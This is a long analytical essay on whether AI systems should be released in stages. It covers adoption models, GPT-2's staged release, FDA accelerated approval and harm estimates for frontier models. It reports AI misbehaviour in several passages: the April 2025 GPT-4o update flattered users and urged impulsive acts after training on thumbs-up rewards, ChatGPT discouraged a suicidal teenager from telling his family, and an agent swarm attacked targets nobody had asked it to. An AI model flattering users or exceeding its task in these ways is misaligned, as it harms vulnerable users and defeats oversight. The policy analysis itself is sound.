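Their argument that companies will adopt too fast is more robust. A company uses the same condition as the planner but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. Suppose, as in one of their examples, that this is the square root of the damage to society. Companies in a sector that would do damage of 4 then act as if the damage were 2, and with the slower technology they switch in about year 29 instead of year 40. Companies may also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for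 a democracy and still profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to adopt it. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### Learning by doing or in the lab

The two models lead to different advice mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that doubts shrink over time at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so society loses only the early benefits by waiting. Gans calls this lab learning. In Gans's own model, people learn only by doing, so a planner who waits learns nothing. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the dispute, concludes that the case for a pause depends on whether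 people can learn during it.

Both sides can point to harms that fit their assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. The British experiment with medical chatbots supports them, because it found a serious weakness using only volunteers and invented cases. Gans replies that tests can catch direct effects but tend to miss what happens once millions of people have adjusted. A trial in one classroom might show that chatbots make homework harder to assess and students less motivated, but not whether schools would later find better ways to teach with them. It would also be hard to learn from a laboratory study how many jobs a chatbot will replace.

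How good do tests have to be before it is better to wait? Take the reversible case again, with m at 30%, where full release is worth 0.43. Suppose that the planner instead allows no use in the first period while researchers study the technology, and that they will detect the harm, if there is any, with probability t. Waiting is then worth

D[b − md + mt(d − b)] = 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.9t),

which exceeds 0.43 if t is above about 75%. Drug trials may well reach that level for common side effects. Tests of how a chatbot changes people's friendships over several years probably don't.

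Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all recognize that their assumptions are incomplete. In their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledged that early adoption may help people learn, which they suggested could justify experiments in a few sectors. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Gans asked for "more small-scale experiments" and for ways to make adoption more reversible. That is more cautious than his model of reversible adoption, in which the best choice is always full release or none.

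### The case for small releases

The model gives that all-or-nothing answer because Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm is proportional to use. If 10% of the population uses a harmful technology, the planner has a 10% chance of noticing the harm. Each additional user then teaches as much as the one before, so if it is worth exposing some people, it is worth exposing everyone. A very small release exposes people to possible harm without teaching the planner enough to justify continuing. With m at 30%, if fewer than 22% of people used the technology, a first period with no detected harm would not persuade the planner to go on.

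For many harms this assumption is much too pessimistic about small releases. Suppose that a full release of a harmful system would produce k cases that somebody recognises, and that the cases are independent. A release to a share x of users then produces kx cases on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − e^(−kx).

If k is 30, a release to 10% of users should produce three cases, and the chance of seeing at least one is 95%. The 3 / F rule for driverless miles uses the same arithmetic. Going from 10% of users to 100% exposes ten times as many people but raises the chance of detection by only five percentage points.

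Putting this curve into Gans's model, with the same b, d and D, changes the advice:

| Chance that the system is harmful | Full release, reversible | 10% release, reversible | Full release, irreversible | 10% release, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.38 | 0.49 |
| 50% | −0.55 | 0.28 | −1.90 | 0.15 |

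Full release is still better when people are fairly sure that the system is safe, because a small release withholds the benefits from the other 90% for a whole period. Once the chance of harm passes about 26%, or about 15% if adoption is irreversible, the small release is better. It also remains worthwhile at levels of doubt where a full release would be reckless. In the reversible case, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 39% for a full release to about 70% for a small one.

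Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a different curve. They assume that the chance of learning something rises less than proportionally with the number of users. If it rises with the square root of that number, for example, a test on 1% of the population has a 10% chance of success and a test on 25% has a 50% chance. The first few users then reveal so much per person that some test is always worth running when a full release looks too risky, provided that the test is reversible and has no fixed cost. If R is the expected later gain from the information divided by the expected loss from exposing people now, the best share of the population to test on under the square-root rule is (R / 2)². That is 25% when R is 1, and 1% when R is 0.2.

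Without regulation, developers would expose too many people. They bear only part of the harm to others and tend to be more optimistic about it, so their R is too high. Under this rule, doubling R quadruples the size of the test. Developers may also skip the test and release to everyone. Taxing the expected harm would not fully correct this, because the right tax depends on a developer's private beliefs, and a developer could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require a limited test when the uncertainty is large, then use the results to decide on wider release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a sign that developers will sometimes voluntarily limit a release to learn from it.

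Software companies have released updates in stages for years, and their experience gives another reason to stop short of a full release. According to *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021), the early stages serve mainly to limit risk, and measurement is most accurate when exactly half the users have the new version. The precision of a comparison depends on x(1 − x), where x is the share of users with the new version, so a 10% release provides 36% as much information as a 50% release. A full release provides none, because it leaves no comparison group. Such a group is needed to detect harms that look like ordinary misfortunes, such as depression or a missed diagnosis, because they can be traced to the system only through a difference in rates. Even the groups of 2.4 million needed to detect a doubling of a one-in-100,000 harm would each be only about half of one percent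 of a product's 500 million users.

A small release is less informative about harms that depend on how many people use the system. If a tenth of job applicants use a chatbot to write their letters, employers may hardly notice, but if nearly all do, employers can no longer use the letters to judge applicants. Detection would then rise slowly at first and steeply later as the release grows, which makes small releases less useful than they are under Gans's straight line. Releasing the system to everyone in one town or school district, instead of to one person in ten everywhere, would solve part of this problem, since people there would experience nearly full use. It would not help with effects on a national election or a global market.

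The release also has to stay small. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Once people have copies, a developer can't withdraw the model, so a planner who had relied on the table's reversible columns would need the irreversible ones instead.

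### What the models leave out

All these calculations treat a first period without visible harm as evidence of safety, which is a mistake if the harm takes longer than that to appear. Suppose that a system has a 30% chance of being harmful, that k is 30, and that only one case in twenty shows up within a year. If 10% of users have the system for a year and no cases appear, the chance that it is harmful is still 27%, because even a harmful system would probably produce no visible cases in that time. A planner who ignored the delay would put the chance at 2%. If the system is harmful, releasing it to everyone would raise the chance of seeing a case within the year from 14% to 78%, but by then the whole population would have been exposed and most cases would not yet have appeared. When harms appear late, it is usually better to keep the release small and wait longer.

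In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how widely a company may deploy the technology at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level of deployment it would choose itself, given what it knows. The company may go more slowly, and if it has private reasons for caution, society benefits from them too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. They assume that deployment can never be undone, so the limit may be stricter than necessary for products that a company can switch off.

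Some harms go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them. In Project Syndicate, Gans gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented the refrigerant Freon. Refrigerators had used Freon and similar gases for about forty years before chemists suggested, in 1974, that such gases could destroy the ozone layer. A wider release would not have led to the discovery much sooner, because no one inspecting a refrigerator would have thought to check the stratosphere.

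In the detection curve, k counts only the cases that somebody recognises. If doctors and users recognise one case in ten instead of all of them, k falls from 30 to 3, and the chance that a 10% release reveals the harm falls from 95% to 26%. A developer could restore the 95% by releasing the system to everyone, or by finding all the cases among the first 10% of users. The second option harms far fewer people. So a developer who wants to justify an early release by what it will teach should first have a way to hear about injuries, which is still largely missing for chatbots.

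Finally, the models add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that payments between people can produce whatever distribution society wants. They also consider limited liability, under which a company pays no more than its revenue, and find that making developers pay for damage afterwards then no longer gives them the right incentives. Gans notes a similar problem between countries. Each can learn from harms elsewhere, so each has a reason to let another deploy first, and there may be too little experimentation overall.

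The same is true of individuals. In the 10% release with m at 30%, each early user expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. A smaller release exposes fewer people to this loss but doesn't reduce it for each of them. An early user who is still there in the second period expects to gain 0.59 from the better-informed decision, for a net gain of 0.39. Someone who waited expects the full 0.59. But a patient who needs the system only once, or a pedestrian it kills, bears the early loss without benefiting from what is learned.

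## What public release has taught in practice

In these models, the first users run a risk so that everyone after them can make better decisions. That is easier to defend if their experience produces knowledge and somebody acts on it. Two records are long enough to check whether this happens. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been releasing language models since 2019 and explaining its reasons as it went. Since 1992, American regulators have let companies sell some drugs early, on condition that the companies find out afterwards whether the drugs help.

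### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly coherent prose, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. Some outsiders thought the danger was exaggerated. The digital rights group EFF took no position on withholding the model, but warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up also carries risks.

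In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and assessing the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a medium version that month, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four research groups studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that results like this made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could still change its plan to release the full model.

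When OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the medium version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" in nine months, and it published the full model.

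Most of this knowledge came from the partners, who could examine the full model while the public could not. In Gans's terms, it was lab learning. The public stages showed mainly that no misuse was visible, which is rather weak evidence because anyone could run the published versions on a private computer, where OpenAI could not watch. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also could not have withdrawn a version that turned out to be dangerous.

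OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave people limited time to study the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, so a much longer delay might have achieved little.

### How staged release became a doctrine

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI instead had customers send their requests to its computers, so it could see how they used the model and cut them off. Access began in June 2020 with a small group, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for more than a year. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and organisations from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of the model's answers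 to make fake articles harder to produce, until a pilot with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

This is good evidence for learning by doing. Tests tend to cover the dangers their designers have thought of, and here the designers had concentrated on the wrong ones. But the company learned these things while access was still restricted, so this isn't evidence for releasing a model to everyone.

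By early 2025 OpenAI had turned the practice into a general principle. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, the point at which AI would transform the world, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could only rehearse for it by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as the company said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, with each system helping developers learn how to make the next one safe. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

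Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused his former employer of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

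The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said it planned to release a model gradually and evaluate the impact after each stage, and the dangers it listed were ordinary ones such as spam. But the company's later account has some basis. Jack Clark, its policy director in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building artificial general intelligence would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. GPT-2 was therefore partly practice for handling such research. But OpenAI could practice for a danger without believing that it would arrive all at once, so Clark's remark doesn't contradict Brundage.

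The quarrel matters because it bears on the burden of proof. Brundage worried that OpenAI was preparing to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". GPT-2 proved harmless, but that does not show that the caution was a mistake. If a company takes precautions whenever it sees a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, nine out of ten of its precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually to find out whether the danger was real while it could still hold the full model back. He supports iterative deployment only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

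Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. The company accepted that some future models might be too risky for general release and suggested limiting those to trusted users or controlled settings.

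### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than two months later, OpenAI made one of the small, frequent changes that should suit this method. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as pursuing human approval single-mindedly, for instance with flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. Other answers were more worrying. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

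OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreement. Together, the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

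The company had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its own account and a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give these results:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the many candidate versions |
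| Trial with a small share of users | They preferred it and were likelier to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some said that it felt off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The two accounts differ about the staff's warning. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's manner had set up a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was much clearer than OpenAI described. In either case, the company's leaders put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

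Users began complaining almost immediately. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Few makers of physical products could reverse a release to hundreds of millions of people that quickly.

OpenAI had already run a smaller trial, but its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. Including more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. A fairly small test for flattery could have revealed the problem. Suppose that the old version flattered people in 20% of its replies and the new one in 30%. Reviewers who read about 300 replies from each would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.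 OpenAI learned from the public release that it needed such a test, but it could have learned this without exposing users to the new version.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, list their known limitations, and invite volunteers to try some versions early. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model had revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the company had paused access and later restored it.

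OpenAI removed the worst version within three or four days, but this only partly fixed the problem. The version it restored dated from late March, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, which included the March one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A less flattering model, GPT-5, became the default in August, more than three months after the withdrawal.

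Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had learned from public use that flattery can hurt people and that people come back for warmth, and it can't always design a product that suits both lessons.

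### Users in distress: what is alleged and what is known

Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received an early sign of trouble in March 2025, when they began getting strange emails from people who said ChatGPT had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or mental distress in conversations, so the company could not see how common such conversations were.

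Some staff had anticipated the problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and users were becoming attached to them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, used a list of questions to test how the underlying model responded to people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and found some of its answers disturbing. Krueger told the *Times* reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, but five years later OpenAI still wasn't looking for the same danger among its own users.

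Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. They describe the case of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking with the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine died two weeks before the April 25 update that OpenAI later withdrew, so that update played no part in his death.

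Many more people have sued since. OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco by December 2026 (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, accuses OpenAI of negligence. A mother makes a similar allegation about her daughter in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder claims that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

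At least ten states are also suing OpenAI. Eight attorneys general filed complaints on October 14, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has sued too, under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next without enough testing. The first allegation is awkward for a company that defends early release as a way to discover faults, because that defense assumes the product still has unknown faults, which is hard to reconcile with telling users it is safe.

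These are all allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI denies liability in at least one related case, over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

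After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, and about the same number had conversations suggesting suicidal plans or intent. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

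Neither these figures nor the lawsuits can show whether ChatGPT causes more suicides than it prevents. Worldwide, about nine people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. In a group of 800 million, that would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be about 720 deaths, far more than the number of lawsuits, but nobody could detect it by counting cases. The lawsuits may still reveal other things, because courts can order a company to hand over internal records it would not have published. But that evidence arrives years after the release, and only if someone who believes they were harmed sues.

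### Drugs sold before the proof

A thumbs-up is easy to collect and usually accompanies a helpful answer, but it measures helpfulness only indirectly. Medicine has long relied on such measures, which doctors call surrogate endpoints, and American law sets a condition on their use.

The Food and Drug Administration created accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this measure is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company generally has to run a further trial to confirm whether patients live longer or better. If the trial doesn't show a benefit, the agency can withdraw the approval.

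A surrogate can be measured in months, while a difference in survival may take years to appear, so relying on surrogates most helps the patients who would have died waiting. This worked well for HIV, where lower levels of virus in the blood did turn out to mean longer lives. Surrogates are less reliable for cancer, because a tumour may shrink for a few months and then grow back just as fast, and a drug's side effects can cancel out its benefit.

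*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, *JAMA*, 2024) examined the accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. It counted each use of a drug separately, because one drug may treat several cancers. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%) of the 46 uses approved more than five years earlier. Of those 46, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

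At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without proof that patients lived longer or better. This happened because the agency often accepts another surrogate in the confirmatory trial. Of the 48 conversions over the whole period, 19 rested on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. A drug can extend that time, which patients may well value, without extending life. A 2019 study by Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of 93 cancer uses approved this way between 1992 and 2017.

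These numbers don't mean that the other drugs were useless. Some trials were unfinished, and in others, patients on the older treatment switched to the new drug when their cancer got worse, which makes a difference in survival harder to detect. Still, after five years or more, fewer than half the drugs in this group had been shown to help patients in the way they presumably cared about most.

Over the period, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, so patients spent less time on drugs that had failed. But the time from approval to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so they waited longer to learn that a drug worked.

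Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow the process could be. The agency approved it in 2011 after a trial with 463 women, in which 36% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The trial hadn't established that the drug made babies healthier, though fewer early births presumably would. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women didn't appear until 2019. The share who gave birth before 35 weeks was 11.0% with the drug and 11.5% with the placebo, and the babies were no healthier.

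Exposing this took a larger trial than the one that had produced the promising result, and selling the drug made the larger trial harder to run. American women could already get Makena from their doctors, and fewer than a quarter of the participants were in the United States. The manufacturer later argued that the women in the second trial were at lower risk than the American patients the agency had approved the drug for. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020 but did not complete it until April 2023, twelve years after approval and more than three years after the trial failed.

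Congress had strengthened the agency's powers a few months earlier, in December 2022. The agency can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, when patients are easier to recruit. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue it diligently. The agency can also withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The *JAMA* study followed approvals only to 2023, so it can't show whether these powers have helped.

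### What makes a release teach

Accelerated approval has a mediocre record, but people can see that it does, which is an advantage over most software. Each approval comes with a question that the company has to answer, so researchers can count how many companies did. Nobody could do the same count for chatbot updates, because developers seldom state in advance what a release is supposed to establish or which result would make them reverse it. OpenAI came close in August 2019, when it named two things that might stop the full release of GPT-2, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough to stop it.

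A trial needs a comparison group and has to measure the harm or benefit that matters. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had a comparison group, since most users still had the old version, and so does a drug trial that measures only tumours, but both can precisely measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicide concern harms that matter, but they are not much use without a comparison group.

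Someone also has to report unwelcome results. OpenAI published a frank account of the April update, but it did so voluntarily and decided what to include. The disagreement about the testers' warning became public only because employees talked to reporters. Drug companies have less choice about what they report. The 2022 law also helps counter the temptation, which any seller faces, to delay a test that could end sales. Suppose that a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing its confirmatory trial, which would end sales. Each year's delay in finishing the trial is then worth about $80 million to the company on average, so even a company that doesn't intend to cheat anyone has very little reason to hurry.

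Finally, someone must be both able and willing to act on the answer. OpenAI could withdraw a model in days, but it kept the March version partly for its other abilities, and it earns more when people use its product more. The Food and Drug Administration has no such stake in sales, but it took years to remove Makena. It is hard to find a developer's speed and a regulator's independence in one institution. California came fairly close when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated failures, because it could amend a permit Waymo needed to operate. No American agency has a comparable permit for chatbots.

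## Harm that is very large or cannot be undone

OpenAI took days to withdraw its April update and the Food and Drug Administration took twelve years to remove Makena, but both could eventually correct their mistakes. Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can still change course. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI developers can rely on doing the same, because some harms could be irreversible or global, and the lesson would come too late.

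### Four features that weaken the case for early release

Early release is harder to justify when the harm is irreversible or very large, when every copy of a system can fail at once, or when people depend on the system too much to give it up. These conditions often occur together, but each causes a different problem.

In deciding whether to release a system, whether anyone can stop a harm from continuing matters more than whether they can undo it. A patient's death from a drug is irreversible, but the drug's maker can withdraw it before it kills others. If a company plants a modified grass that spreads in the wild, it may learn exactly what went wrong and still be unable to stop the spread. L, the later harm that people avoid through learning, is then close to zero in the basic calculation.

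A very large harm can be reversible. A failure that stopped all card payments in a country for a week might cost billions and do little lasting damage. But one such loss can cancel out many good years, which makes a good record misleading. A system that brings benefits of $1 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss does twice as much harm as good on average. Yet it has about a 60% chance of running for 50 years without the loss.

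When every copy of a system fails at once, regulators lose the chance to stop the harm early. Compare two fleets of driverless cars that each kill 100 people a year on average. In the first, the deaths happen separately, and a regulator who halts the fleet after ten of them prevents about 90. In the second, there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes every car fail at once and kills 10,000 people. The regulator will probably see no deaths, and if the failure happens, it may be over before anyone can act.

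Once people depend on a system, withdrawing it can cause more harm than keeping it, even if the system is worse than what it replaced. Suppose a new system harms 12 people per million uses and the old method harmed 10. Withdrawing the new system early would prevent two harms per million uses. After ten years, however, people may have lost the skills or sold the equipment that the old method required, so returning to it would harm 15 people per million uses. Withdrawal would then add three harms per million uses, even if everyone agreed that the release had been a mistake.

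### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it later. Somebody can still build on wild land next year, but nobody can restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that this difference counts in favour of waiting, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks. Option value is the economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

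The same reasoning applies to a system that nobody can withdraw after release. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system is safe and brings benefits worth 10, including 1 in the first year, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and does damage worth 60.

| Plan | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −60 | 3.0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 9 | −60 | 2.1 |
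| Wait a year, learn whether it is safe, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Releasing now has a positive average result, but waiting a year is much better if researchers can use that time to find out whether the system is safe. That information is worth 6, the difference between the last two rows. Even imperfect tests can justify the wait. If they would detect the harm with probability t, waiting gives 2.1 + 6t, which is better than releasing now when t is above 15%.

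Waiting has no option value if the research could not change the decision, or if people can learn only through use, as in the irreversible case of Gans's model. If people could withdraw a harmful system after a year and limit the damage to 5, immediate release would give 8.5, slightly more than waiting.

Waiting also causes irreversible harm, because a patient who dies during the wait cannot use the drug later. In the example, this harm is small because only a tenth of the benefit comes in the first year. If more than two-thirds came in that year, immediate release would be better even though a year's research would settle the question. A drug for people with months to live may well provide that much of its benefit in the first year.

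### The precautionary principle

Nobody can fill in such a table with much confidence when the danger is new. The best-known guide for these cases is the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this, since most people buy insurance without being certain they will need it, but it leaves open how much precaution to take. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a strong version, under which activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not go ahead unless people fully understand their possible harmful effects.

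The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, applied to all risks, forbids waiting as well as acting. Patients may die whether a new drug is sold or withheld, and nobody fully understands what will happen in either case. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people pay attention to some risks and overlook others. He does accept a narrower principle for catastrophes.

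The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which requires it to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to choose the least costly of the consistent precautions.

Steel's reply answers Sunstein, but it limits where the precautionary principle is useful. A rule against anything that might kill someone forbids both deploying robotaxis and banning them, so for ordinary road deaths regulators have to compare the total deaths under each choice instead. But if the rule covers only what could plausibly kill millions, it might forbid publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons without also forbidding a few months' delay.

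A rule against very large or irreversible harm might also forbid a very long delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also warns, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that refusing to build it may leave it to authoritarian powers. If either belief is right, stopping AI altogether could also lead to millions of deaths. Holding back one model, or one form of access to it, is therefore easier to defend consistently than a permanent ban.

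### The expected harm of a frontier model

Frontier models, the most advanced language models, can have all four features that weaken the case for early release. Amodei's main example is the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

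Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to compare some of these dangers with a fixed limit. For cybercrime, they start with the baseline harm, which they put at $500 billion a year worldwide without AI, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. The expected harm from each kind is

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Anterola and colleagues then estimate the harm that a model adds. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. In their baseline, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks and demand a ransom. Half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that public access to the model would lead to 5,000 more attempts, 60% of them successful, which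 adds $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that the model adds $67.9 billion.

The last step is to adjust for exposure, which is how much of the danger remains under each form of release:

| Who can use the model | Exposure, compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with their own copy of the weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's computers (public access) | 100% | $67.9 billion |
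| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

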